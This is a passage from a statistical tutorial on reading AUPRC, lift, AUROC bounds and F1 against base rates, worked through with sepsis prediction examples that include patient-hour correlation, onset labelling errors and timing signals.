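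On a finite test set, a random ranking's expected average precision is slightly higher than the base rate. This is because average precision averages precision only at the ranks that hold a positive, and each positive counts towards the precision at its own rank. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, gives an example with five documents, two of them relevant. The mean average precision over all ten possible orders is 0.593, although the base rate is 0.40.

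The exact value takes only a few steps to derive. Let *N* be the number of rows and *m* the number of positives.

1. The row at rank *i* is positive with probability *m* / *N*.
2. If it is, each of the *i* − 1 rows above it is positive with probability (*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1). The expected precision at rank *i* is then [1 + (*i* − 1)(*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1)] / *i*.
3. Multiplying the two, adding up over all ranks and dividing by *m* gives

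expected average precision = (*m* − 1) / (*N* − 1) + (*H* / *N*) × (*N* − *m*) / (*N* − 1),

where *H* is the *N*-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*, or roughly ln *N* + 0.577. For Bestgen's five documents this is 1/4 + (2.283 / 5) × 3/4 = 0.593, as it should be. Bestgen himself gives a computing procedure. Resta (2012), in *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker*, had already obtained a closed expression, and Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2026), in *Average precision at cutoff k under random rankings*, prove a more general formula for the top *k* rows of a list, which turns into the one above when *k* = *N*.

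| Rows | Positives | Base rate | Chance level | Chance level / base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.371 | 1.86 |
| 600 | 6 | 1% | 0.0199 | 1.99 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.0019 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.0109 | 1.09 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.0101 | 1.01 |

Bestgen calls the base rate an excellent approximation for collections of at least 600 documents, because the gap is then below 0.01. That threshold is too lenient for a rare outcome. With 600 rows and 6 positives, the gap is just under 0.01, but the base rate is only 0.01, so the true chance level is nearly twice the base rate. When positives are rare, the ratio in the last column depends mainly on how many there are. It is close to 1 + (*H* − 1) / *m*, and since *H* grows very slowly with the number of rows, adding more negatives hardly changes it.

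### The lowest possible area

A ranking can also do worse than chance. The worst one places every negative above every positive. To reach a recall of *r* it must first flag all the negatives and then a share *r* of the positives, so its precision is *br* / (1 − *b* + *br*). No ranking of the same rows can have a lower precision at that recall. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, integrate this expression over all levels of recall and obtain the smallest area that any model can get:

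minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*) / *b*.

For rare outcomes this is about *b* / 2. At a base rate of 1%, AUPRC therefore ranges from 0.005 for a perfectly reversed ranking, through 0.01 for a random one, to 1 for a perfect one. An AUPRC below the base rate means that the ranking is worse than chance on that test set, but all such values lie between 0.005 and 0.01. On the AUROC scale, worse-than-chance rankings range from 0 to 0.5. A strongly inverted model, perhaps the result of a sign error in the code, is therefore much easier to spot from its AUROC than from its AUPRC.

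The minimum possible AUPRC rises as the classes become more balanced. Boyd and colleagues calculate that discarding negatives to raise the base rate from 1% to 50% raises this minimum by about 0.3, an increase that comes from the sampling alone and doesn't depend on the model.

### Lift and other ways to rescale AUPRC

Lift, the ratio of AUPRC to the base rate, is about 1 for a random ranking in a large test set. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of faulty tool calls by language models, uses the name "normalized AUPR" for this ratio, and *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) uses "enrichment ratio".

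Lift is most useful when a low AUPRC looks like failure. In *CODE-II*, Abreu, Paixão and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to recognise 66 findings on electrocardiograms and reported the prevalence of each finding next to its AUPRC. For one rhythm disorder, present in 0.3% of the test recordings, AUPRC was only 0.074, but that is roughly 25 times what random scores would achieve.

Lift adjusts for the chance level, but its maximum still depends on the base rate. A perfect model has an AUPRC of 1, so its lift is 1 / *b*, which is 100 at a base rate of 1% and only 3.8 at 26%. Lübberstedt and colleagues report a lift of 1.5 for bacterial infections, which had a base rate of 26%, and 6.1 for the far rarer myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone-marrow disorders. The AUROCs were much closer, at 0.66 and 0.71. Much of the difference in lift probably comes from the higher maximum at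 the lower base rate.

Two other versions fix the ceiling at 1. Boyd and colleagues subtract the minimum area and divide by the distance from the minimum to 1. The alternative is to subtract the base rate and divide by 1 − *b*. Here is what each version gives at the 2.9% base rate of the Massachusetts hospital visits, where the Epic model had an AUPRC of 0.24:

| Measure | Reversed ranking | Random ranking | Epic model | Perfect ranking |
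|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Lift | 0.5 | 1 | 8.3 | 34.5 |
| Rescaled from the minimum | 0 | 0.015 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Rescaled from the base rate | −0.015 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |

Boyd and colleagues reject the last version because its lower end depends on the base rate and because a negative area seems counter-intuitive. Their own version has the same range for every test set, which helps when averaging over several of them. But the score it gives a random ranking depends on the base rate, and is 0.015 here and 0.28 when half the rows are positive. For checking whether a model beats chance, a scale with zero at chance is easier to read, and a negative value shows that the model scored below chance.

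Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, object to the scale of precision itself. They argue that precision, recall and F1 belong on a harmonic scale, where one averages reciprocals, and that the ordinary mean inside AUPRC has no justification. Their remedy replaces precision with precision gain,

precision gain = (precision − *b*) / [(1 − *b*) × precision],

and recall with recall gain, which has the same form. Both are 0 at the base rate and 1 at perfection. Flagging every row gives a precision gain of 0 and a recall gain of 1 at any base rate, straight lines between points become correct, and the area under the new curve has a direct link to the expected F1, also on a gain scale.

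In the first section's example, with a recall *R* of 80%, a false positive rate *F* of 10% and a base rate of 1%, precision was 7.5% and precision gain is 0.875. The formula for precision gain reduces to 1 − *F* / *R*, so it stays at 0.875 no matter how many negatives are added at random. Recall gain does change with the base rate, which makes it awkward to use for rare outcomes. At a base rate of 1%, a recall of 9% corresponds to a recall gain of 0.90. Nine tenths of the horizontal axis therefore describes alarms that miss at least 91% of positives, which few hospitals would want.

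The area can also be undefined. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, note that calculating it requires a point on the curve where recall equals the base rate. With 10 positives in 10,000 rows, ranking a positive first takes recall straight to 10%, far past the 0.1% where the curve should begin. They offer a partial area that can be calculated because it starts at a higher recall gain, but values from two studies are then comparable only if both use the same starting point.

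### How far chance can stray

All these chance levels are averages over many random rankings, so a random ranking's score on a single test set can differ from them. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, made 100 runs of random predictions at each ratio of positives to negatives they tested, from 99:1 to 1:99, and recorded the mean and spread of several measures. Mean AUPRC rose roughly linearly with the share of positives, as expected from theory, while mean AUROC stayed near 0.5 throughout.

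The spread is more surprising. Runs with an above-average AUROC exceeded the mean by as much as 0.25 on average, so a random model could easily score 0.75. For AUPRC, the upward deviation was up to about 0.10. Hermary and colleagues count this relatively low variance in AUPRC's favour, but where chance is 0.01, a deviation of 0.10 would be ten times the base rate.

The AUROC figure also suggests that the test sets were very small. With only one positive row, random scores are equally likely to put it at any rank, so AUROC is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average upward deviation from 0.5 is exactly 0.25. With 1,000 positives among 100,000 independent rows, the standard deviation of a random AUROC is about 0.009.

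The variance formula of Manzhos and colleagues gives the corresponding figures for average precision. In that large test set, a random ranking scores 0.0101 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.0004, so even 0.012 would be hard to explain by luck if the rows were independent. With 10 positives in 10,000 rows, the mean is 0.0019 and the standard deviation is about 0.004, twice the mean. The distribution is also very skewed. One random ranking in a thousand puts a positive first, which makes average precision at least 0.10, a hundred times the base rate.

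This can explain odd results in small subgroups. Among Lübberstedt and colleagues' patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, the model had an AUROC of 0.50 for myelodysplastic syndromes but a lift of 1.3. The researchers warn that 21 cases were too few for a stable estimate. If at most 21 of the subgroup's 853 rows were positive, random scores would produce an average lift of about 1.3 or more, so the two numbers do not conflict.

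For a model with some skill, the number of positives again limits what one can know. Boyd, Eng and Page compared ways of putting a confidence interval around AUPRC on simulated data. They recommend two simple formulas that use the number of positives *n* as the sample size and ignore the number of negatives. One of them, the logit interval, works on the log-odds of the AUPRC estimate *A*, with a standard error of 1 / √(*nA*(1 − *A*)). For an AUPRC of 0.05 it gives:

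| Positives | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.038 to 0.065 |
| 100 | 0.021 to 0.115 |
| 20 | 0.007 to 0.28 |

At a base rate of 1%, the model with 20 positives has a lift of 5 and an interval that still includes chance.

### Hours from the same patient

These formulas assume independent rows, but patient-hours are not independent. A patient's blood pressure and model score at 3 p.m. resemble those at 2 p.m. With a six-hour horizon, 1,000 positive hours come from about 170 septic patients or slightly more. If each patient's six hours carried no more information than one hour, the interval for an AUPRC of 0.05 would widen from 0.038–0.065 to about 0.026–0.095. The correct width is somewhere between these two, depending on how quickly scores change.

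Correlation between a patient's hourly scores also raises the chance level. In a hypothetical dataset of 400 patients with 60 hours each, 20 patients develop sepsis and have six positive hours each. If every hour gets its own random score, the formula gives a chance lift of 1.08. If each patient instead gets one random score for the whole stay, all of that patient's hours move together in the ranking. The calculation then works as if there were only 400 rows and 20 positives, and the chance lift is 1.27.

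A bootstrap can account for the correlation between a patient's hours if it resamples whole patients, each with all their hours. It draws a new test set from the old one with replacement, recomputes AUPRC, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing single hours would treat neighbouring hours as independent evidence and make the interval too narrow. Abreu and colleagues could draw single electrocardiograms because their test set held one recording per patient.

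Boyd, Eng and Page advise drawing positives and negatives separately, so that the base rate stays fixed. The equivalent here is to draw septic and non-septic patients separately. The share of positive hours will still vary a little because stays differ in length, so the lift in each round should be based on that round's base rate. Even this interval is rough, because every round reuses the records of the same 20 septic patients.

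A permutation test estimates how often a model with no skill would score this well. For independent rows, a formula can be used instead. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the mean and variance of AUPRC under random selection, which researchers had previously simulated. For patient-hours, shuffling the hourly labels across the whole test set breaks up the runs of positive hours and understates how much AUPRC varies by chance.

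A better test keeps each patient's sequence of scores intact and reassigns the onsets. In each round, the researcher picks as many patients as actually had sepsis, gives each an onset hour taken from a real septic patient, relabels the hours before it and drops the hours after it. The new onset must fall within the patient's record, and because real septic records stop at onset, the researcher should exchange onsets between patients with records of similar length. The *p*-value is the share of rounds in which AUPRC is at least as high as the original.

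Keeping the real onset hours makes the test stricter. In the Boston data of Tuttle and colleagues, both the onsets and the model's alarms clustered in the first hours after admission. On such data, a model that only scored every patient higher early in the stay would have an AUPRC above the base rate, but it would not pass this permutation test, because the reassigned onsets fall in the same early hours.

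## When an AUPRC near the base rate means the ranking has failed

An AUPRC near the base rate means that the rows a model scores highest are hardly more likely to be positive than the average row. The rest of the ranking may still be informative, depending on how close the AUPRC is to the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, an AUPRC of at most 0.011 limits AUROC to about 0.60, but an AUPRC of 0.02 is compatible with an AUROC of 0.78. Both figures assume that the AUPRC, AUROC and base rate describe the same rows and that the labels are right, assumptions that often fail in sepsis forecasting.

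### The inference step by step

The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A random ranking has an expected AUPRC equal to the base rate, or a little more when positives are few.
2. The model's AUPRC is close to that chance level as a ratio.
3. Luck could easily produce the remaining gap.
4. Therefore the model does not concentrate positives among its highest scores.

How close an AUPRC is to the base rate has to be measured as a ratio, because the difference can be tiny when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 1%, an AUPRC of 0.02 is only 0.01 above chance, but it is twice the AUPRC expected from a random ranking.

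A model's AUPRC can be close to the base rate even when luck is unlikely to explain the difference. In the earlier test set with 1,000 positives among 100,000 rows, a model with an AUPRC of 0.012 is almost certainly better than chance, but a lift of 1.2 is of little use on a ward. With only 10 positives among 10,000 rows, a random ranking can easily reach four times the base rate, so a lift of 4 could be luck.

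When positives are few, an AUPRC whose gap above the base rate could be due to luck is only weak evidence that the ranking has failed. In the earlier example with 20 positives and an AUPRC of 0.05, the 95% interval ran from 0.007 to 0.28, so at a base rate of 1% the data were consistent with both a useless model and a very good one. Before concluding that a ranking has failed, a reader should check that the upper end of the interval is also near the base rate.

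AUROC usually detects a weak ranking more reliably than AUPRC, so it can sometimes distinguish a model from chance when AUPRC on the same rows cannot. Beam simulated test sets of 10,000 rows with 100 positives and bell-shaped score distributions, and converted the uncertainty in AUPRC to the AUROC scale to compare the two. For a model with a true AUROC of 0.65, 95% of the estimated AUROCs fell between 0.596 and 0.702, and the converted AUPRC interval was around 30% wider. The difference was larger on real data, where a logistic regression predicted hospital readmission for diabetes patients. About 9% of the 69,973 records were positive, AUROC was 0.646, and AUPRC was 0.166, a lift of just under 2. The interval was 0.014 wide for AUROC and 0.025 for the converted AUPRC.

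### How much AUROC a low AUPRC allows

The conclusion above concerns only the top of the ranking. To find out what a low AUPRC implies for the whole ranking, it helps to write both areas as averages over recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUROC is one minus the false positive rate averaged over the scores of the positives, and give a matching expression for AUPRC. Let *F*(*r*) be the false positive rate at the threshold where recall is *r*, and let *b* be the base rate. With integrals running from 0 to 1,

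AUROC = 1 − ∫ *F*(*r*) d*r*

AUPRC = ∫ *br* / [*br* + (1 − *b*)*F*(*r*)] d*r*.

These two identities imply a lower bound on AUPRC for curves for a whole population. The bound is derived here, not quoted from the paper, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which for positive functions *u* and *v* can take the form ∫(*u*² / *v*) ≥ (∫*u*)² / ∫*v*.

1. Let *u* = √(*br*) and *v* = *br* + (1 − *b*)*F*(*r*). Then *u*² / *v* is the precision at recall *r*, and its integral is AUPRC.
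2. The integral of *u* is (2/3)√*b*, and its square is 4*b*/9.
3. The integral of *v* is *b*/2 + (1 − *b*)(1 − AUROC).
4. Therefore

AUPRC ≥ (4*b*/9) / [*b*/2 + (1 − *b*)(1 − AUROC)].

A higher AUROC makes the denominator smaller, which forces AUPRC up, so a known AUPRC sets an upper limit on AUROC. The second column of the next table gives that limit at a base rate of 1%, and lower base rates hardly change it.

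| Lift | Highest AUROC for any ranking | Highest AUROC if risk never falls as the score rises | AUROC with bell-curve scores of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Only an unusual ranking reaches the highest AUROC possible at a given lift. At a lift of 1.0, that ranking's precision is zero at the top and rises to 1.5% at full recall. Its highest scores belong almost entirely to negatives, but about a third of the negatives rank below every positive, which raises AUROC to 0.56.

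Most models that work at all behave more sensibly, in that rows with higher scores are at least as risky as rows with lower ones. Precision then never improves as the threshold drops, so the ratio *g*(*r*) = *F*(*r*)/*r* never falls as recall grows. Precision equals *b* / [*b* + (1 − *b*)*g*], a convex function of *g*, so its average is at least its value at the average of *g* (Jensen's inequality). And because *g* is largest where *r* is largest, the average of *g* is at most 2(1 − AUROC). Together these give a stricter bound,

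AUPRC ≥ *b* / [*b* + 2(1 − *b*)(1 − AUROC)].

For such a model, an AUPRC exactly equal to the base rate implies an AUROC of 0.5, but at a lift of 2 the AUROC can still be 0.75.

With bell-curve scores, a lift of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.66, which is within the range of current research models. *Actionwave* (Peng, Hobley and colleagues, 2026) compared models that predict from bedside waveforms such as heart traces. Changing how a model converts the waveform into input raised its sepsis AUROC from 0.630 to 0.669. If its scores followed bell curves and the base rate were 1%, these AUROCs would correspond to AUPRCs of about 0.017 and 0.021. Someone who saw only those AUPRCs might dismiss both versions as random.

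The bounds only set a maximum for AUROC. Suppose a model ranks 5 of 1,000 positives at the top and the other 995 below all 99,000 negatives. Its AUPRC is 0.01, equal to the base rate, but its AUROC is 0.005. A model can therefore have an AUPRC near the base rate even when it ranks most positives below the negatives.

On a finite test set without ties, replacing the integrals with sums gives almost the same bound for average precision, with a slightly larger value in place of *b*/2. The AUROC and AUPRC measured on one test set must therefore be consistent with each other, although sampling error can still make either differ from its population value.

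### Two models with an AUROC of 0.75

Models A and B both score 100,000 patient-hours, of which 1,000 are positive, and both have an AUROC of 0.75.

Model A ranks half of the negatives below every positive and mixes the other half with the positives at random. Its false positive rate is always half its recall, so its precision is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.0198 at every threshold. Its AUPRC is therefore 0.020, a lift of 2.

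Model B's false positive rate at recall *r* is *F*(*r*) = *r*³, so its AUROC is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Its precision at recall *r* is 1 / (1 + 99*r*²). Integrating this over recall from 0 to 1 gives an AUPRC of arctan(√99) / √99 = 0.148, almost 15 times the base rate.

| Recall | Precision of model A | Precision of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
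| 100% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If nurses can check only the 1,000 highest-scoring hours, they will find about 200 positives with model B, about 20 with model A and 10 with random choice. Model A's low AUPRC reflects its poor performance in this use. But a hospital could also use model A to decide which patients need no extra checks, since its 49,500 lowest-scoring hours contain no positives. Model A also does better at high recall, raising 39,600 false alarms to catch 80% of the positive hours, while model B raises about 50,700.

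Model A has the lowest AUPRC possible at an AUROC of 0.75 among models whose risk never falls as the score rises. If the scores for positive and negative cases followed normal distributions with equal variance, the same AUROC would give an AUPRC of about 0.04.

Real tests can differ just as much. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (Su, Yuan and Zhu, 2013) reanalysed a breast-screening trial of over 42,000 women, 335 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 15 months. Radiologists' ratings of digital mammograms had an AUROC of 0.753 and an AUPRC of 0.144 at a base rate of 0.78%, a result close to model B's.

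The same paper compares blood markers for late-stage prostate cancer in 83 patients and 82 healthy controls. To imitate screening, Su and colleagues copied each control 100 times, which brought the base rate to about 1%. One marker then had an AUROC of 0.783 and an AUPRC of 0.571. Another had a higher AUROC, 0.857, but an AUPRC of only 0.062. (Copying controls should not change AUROC, yet the AUROC of the first of these markers fell from 0.849 to 0.783 along the way, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

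Su and colleagues also give an approximate rule that helps to interpret a low AUPRC. After rescaling both areas so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1,

(AUPRC − *b*) / (1 − *b*) ≈ β × (2 × AUROC − 1),

where β is the precision at the top of the ranking. They derived it for a simplified curve made of two straight segments, and in their simulations it also worked for bell-curve scores. For model A, β is 0.0198 and the rule is exact. For model B, β comes out at 0.28, which is the model's precision once it has found about 16% of the positives. If the left side is near zero, then either AUROC is near 0.5 or precision at the top is low. AUPRC alone can't tell these apart, so a reader needs AUROC as well.

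An AUROC of 0.5, however, does not imply an AUPRC near the base rate. Suppose a model ranks half of the positives above every negative and the other half below every negative. A random positive then outscores a random negative half of the time, so AUROC is 0.5. But precision is 100% until recall reaches 50%, so AUPRC is about 0.50, fifty times a base rate of 1%. Something similar could happen if a model recognised sepsis well in closely monitored patients but gave its lowest scores to patients with few measurements, some of whom were also about to become septic. The model would be valuable for detecting half of the cases, but using its low scores to rule out sepsis would be dangerous.

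### Small AUPRCs and mismatched base rates

At a base rate of 0.5%, an AUPRC of 0.05 is ten times the chance level, although it looks like a failure to readers used to AUROC. Dutta and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.05 for individual predictions with a 24-hour horizon and 0.24 for whole hospital visits, and attribute the low precision to how rarely sepsis follows any single prediction.

The mistake is easy to make when a paper states only the share of patients with sepsis. Suppose a model has an hourly AUPRC of 0.05 on the eICU cohort described earlier. Dividing it by the share of septic stays, 4.6%, gives a lift of 1.1, which suggests the model has failed, but dividing it by the hourly base rate, at most 0.53%, gives a lift of at least 9.4.

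Readers can use the lower bound to detect this error without access to the data. Suppose the same model has an hourly AUROC of 0.80. If the base rate were 4.6%, its AUPRC would be at least 0.096. An AUPRC of 0.05 is possible only if the base rate is below about 2.3%, so the 4.6% must have been calculated from different rows.

The opposite mistake, dividing a stay-level AUPRC by an hourly base rate, makes a model look better than it is. If 5% of stays are septic, a random ranking of stays has an AUPRC of about 0.05, and dividing that by an hourly base rate of 0.5% gives a lift of 10.

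Filtering the rows can also change the base rate without anyone noticing. When Dutta and colleagues kept only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, AUROC fell to 0.75 but AUPRC rose to 0.38. The most likely explanation is that sepsis was more common among the remaining visits, in which case the higher AUPRC would not mean a better ranking. Peng and colleagues point out that lengthening the gap between a prediction and the predicted event can also change which episodes are eligible and how common the outcome is. The base rate therefore has to be recalculated for each filter and each gap.

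### Very few positives

The subgroups in the Massachusetts study show how misleading AUPRC can be when positives are rare. The next table uses the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which US public-health authorities designed for surveillance.

| Subgroup | Visits with sepsis | Base rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged from the emergency department | 6 of 135,163 | 0.004% | 0.98 | 0.02 | about 450 |
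| Most urgent triage level | 146 of 1,245 | 11.7% | 0.65 | 0.17 | 1.4 |

The AUPRC is more than eight times higher in the most urgent group, although the model ranks those patients much less well. In the discharged group, the exact chance level is about 0.00013, roughly three times the base rate, because there are only six positives. The AUPRC of 0.02 is about 150 times that chance level. Its 95% interval runs from 0.00 to 0.13, so how far it exceeds chance is very uncertain. The AUROC of 0.98 is hard to attribute to luck even with six cases, because the average of six random ranks would fall in the top 2% less than once in ten million attempts.

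Neither AUROC nor AUPRC is worth reporting when there is only one positive case. Among 1,397 patients admitted through obstetrics, one had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, and the model's AUROC was 0.80. That places the septic patient at about rank 280, so average precision is about 1/280, or 0.0036. This is five times the base rate but below 0.0056, the average for random rankings. That average exceeds the base rate because random rankings occasionally put the one positive near the top and score very highly. The published AUPRC is 0.00. By the surveillance definition, there was again one obstetric patient with sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.04.

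The reported confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.80 is 0.78 to 0.81. The researchers obtained it by resampling visits, but resampling can only repeat the one septic patient in the data. The interval therefore reflects only variation among the other patients and does not indicate how the model would rank another septic patient.

### Wrong onset times and early alarms

Errors in the labels can push AUPRC down to the base rate even if the model is excellent. For example, a model might rank the 1,000 patient-hours that fall within six hours before a true onset above the other 99,000, with random order within each group. If the recorded onset is late, the positive labels also move later, and some or all of them fall on hours the model ranked low.

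| Delay in the recorded onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 6 hours | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In this example, a six-hour delay makes a perfect forecaster look random. Two common definitions of onset can differ by that much for the same patient, as the example in the first section showed. Real scores change slowly, so the hours next to the correct ones also tend to score high, and the delay lowers measured performance less than it does here. Cohen and colleagues found that the choice of onset rule changed AUROC by up to 6 percentage points, about as much as the choice of model.

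If several quite different methods all perform at chance level, it makes sense to suspect the labels before the methods. In *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022) tried to predict respiratory failure in intensive care. Every method gave nearly random results, which they attribute to ambiguous labels. When they instead predicted the start of mechanical ventilation, a related but more clearly defined event, the methods compared with one another much as they had on other tasks. This supports their explanation, although ventilation may simply be easier to predict.

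Early alarms are a milder version of the same problem. If the horizon is six hours, an alarm seven hours before onset counts as false. Yèche and colleagues show that recall falls steadily as the time to the event increases. They also show that errors are most common near the edge of the horizon, where the label can change within an hour even though the patient's condition is nearly the same. They consider these errors less serious than missing an event that is about to happen.

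Counting events instead of hours can therefore give a very different result. In their test on circulatory failure, 4.3% of time points were positive and the horizon was 12 hours. With the threshold set for 50% precision, their best model flagged 32% of the positive time points, but it raised at least one alarm in the 12 hours before 92.5% of the events.

But early alarms alone rarely bring AUPRC close to the base rate. Suppose a model gives equally high scores to all twelve hours before each onset and low scores to everything else. With a six-hour horizon, half of its top-ranked hours are positive, so its AUPRC is about 0.5. For early alarms to lower its precision to 1%, they would have to start 600 hours before onset.

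The exception is a model whose alarms fall almost entirely outside the horizon. If a model gives high scores only from 7 to 12 hours before onset, and random scores otherwise, its AUPRC with a 6-hour horizon is at chance level. With a 12-hour horizon, its AUPRC rises to about 0.53, while the base rate doubles to 2%.

Papers that count events differ in how they score such a model. Ou and Li count a septic stay as detected if the model raises an alarm at any time before onset, so lead times can exceed their six-hour label. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) also uses a stricter measure called alarm precision, the share of alarms that fall within the horizon of an event. The model with alarms seven to twelve hours ahead would detect every septic stay by Ou and Li's rule, but with a six-hour horizon its alarm precision would be close to zero.

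### Timing signals that look like skill

An AUPRC clearly above the base rate can also mislead, because a model may learn when sepsis tends to occur without learning much about the patient. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* measured how well models perform with timing information alone. It used public intensive-care records from two hospital systems, with a 12-hour horizon, and tested the models on patients not in the training data.

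| Information given to the model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw clinical values and measurement counts, without hour of stay | 0.681 |
| Hour of stay only | 0.728 |
| Hour of stay and measurement counts | 0.761 |
| Hour of stay, measurement counts and raw clinical values | 0.779 |

The measurement counts record how often staff measured each variable in the previous six hours, but not the results. Adding the results, including blood pressure and temperature, raised AUROC by only 0.018. Hour of stay alone performed better than the raw clinical values. Nurses measure more often when they are worried, so these counts, like the orders discussed earlier, partly reflect what staff already suspect.

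These results are evidence about AUROC only, because the audit sampled its negative hours and an AUPRC from the same rows would not apply to a ward. As a rough guide, if an AUROC of 0.761 held on hourly data with a base rate of 1%, the lower bound on AUPRC would be 0.018. A model could then achieve a lift of nearly 2 without using any clinical values. The permutation test described earlier, which keeps the real onset hours, guards against part of this effect, but it doesn't remove the information in measurement counts.

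*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* also measured the effect of letting the same patients appear in both training and test data. A model that filled gaps with the patient's last known value reached an AUROC of 0.887 when each test patient's hours were split at random between the two sets, but 0.740 when no patient appeared in both. The advantage disappeared when the training data included only those of a test patient's earlier hours whose outcome was already known at the time of prediction. Splitting hours at random can therefore hide a ranking that would do much worse on new patients.

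### Checks, in order

The checks begin with arithmetic, because a wrong base rate makes all the later ones meaningless.

1. Count the positives and the rows in the exact test set behind the AUPRC, with the same unit, horizon, exclusions and weights. If the AUPRC is an average over several test sets, do this for each of them. Boyd and colleagues warn that a single set with a higher base rate can pull the average up.
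2. Confirm that the AUPRC is average precision, with tied scores treated as one group. Divide it by the base rate, or by the exact chance level if there are fewer than about 200 positives.
3. Put the AUROC from the same rows into the lower bound. If the reported AUPRC is below the minimum by more than rounding can explain, at least one of the numbers describes different rows or contains an error.
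4. Count the septic patients, not just the positive hours, and calculate an interval by resampling whole patients. Conclude that the ranking has failed only if the upper end of the interval is also close to chance. With fewer than about 20 septic patients, the data will rarely settle the question.
5. Repeat the evaluation with another reasonable onset rule and with a longer horizon, and compare each AUPRC with its own base rate. A large rise in lift points to the labels or to early alarms.
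6. On patients who were not in the training data, compare the model with one that knows only the hour of stay and the measurement counts. If the two are about equal, the clinical values are adding little.
7. If lift is still near 1 and AUROC is near 0.5, treat the ranking as random. If lift is below 2 but AUROC is 0.65 or higher, look at the lowest scores. The model may be unable to say who will become septic but still be able to identify many patients who won't.

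## F1, its threshold and its floor

AUPRC averages precision over every level of recall, but a hospital runs its alarm at a single threshold. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold into a number between 0 and 1. Like AUPRC, it depends on the base rate, but it also depends on how the researchers chose the threshold, so the same ranking can have very different F1 scores. Model B from the previous section has an F1 of 0.108, 0.205 or 0.056 under three common choices.

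### A score without true negatives

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which in counts comes to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The first section's table of 100,000 patient-hours had 800, 9,900 and 200 of them, so F1 is 1,600 / 11,700, or 0.137. The ordinary mean of that model's recall (80%) and precision (7.5%) would be 0.44. A harmonic mean never exceeds twice the smaller of its two numbers, so the low precision keeps F1 low here.

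The F1 formula does not use the table's 89,100 true negatives. Adding a million negative hours that the model never flags would raise AUROC and leave F1 at 0.137. Adding typical negative hours would lower F1, because the model would flag 10% of them.

F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. If "no sepsis" were the positive class, the same table would give an F1 of 0.946. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Here it is 0.54, only slightly above the 0.50 of a system that never raises an alarm. Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, predicted which of 17,018 Brazilian patients with COVID-19 would need kidney replacement therapy; 9.5% did. Their model's macro-F1 was 0.695, but its F1 for the patients who needed the therapy was only 0.439.

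### The floor

A system that flags every row has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate *b*, so its F1 is

2*b* / (1 + *b*).

Flagging every row at a base rate of 1% gives an F1 of 0.0198, so an F1 of 0.02 shows no skill. Flagging a random share *q* of the rows at base rate *b* gives about 2*bq* / (*b* + *q*), which grows with *q*. At the same 1% base rate, it is 0.010 for a random 1% of rows and 0.0196 for a random half. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a model with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything.

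The floor rises quickly with the base rate. In the trauma dataset of Jin and colleagues, it is 0.10 for patient-nights and 0.51 for admissions. An F1 of 0.40 would be good for patient-nights, but for admissions it would be worse than flagging everyone. Hermary and colleagues point out that random predictions score below 0.1 when 5% of rows are positive, so a modest F1 can be far above chance.

A model's F1 can fall below the floor even if the model ranks rows well, because its threshold may be so high that it misses nearly every positive row. The best F1 over all thresholds can't fall below the floor, since the lowest threshold flags every row.

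### Half the best F1

Many programs flag a row when its predicted probability reaches 50%, which is usually a bad choice for a rare outcome. If model A is calibrated, its riskiest rows have a predicted probability of 1.98%, so it flags nothing at that threshold. F1 is then zero by the count formula but undefined as a harmonic mean, because precision is zero divided by zero.

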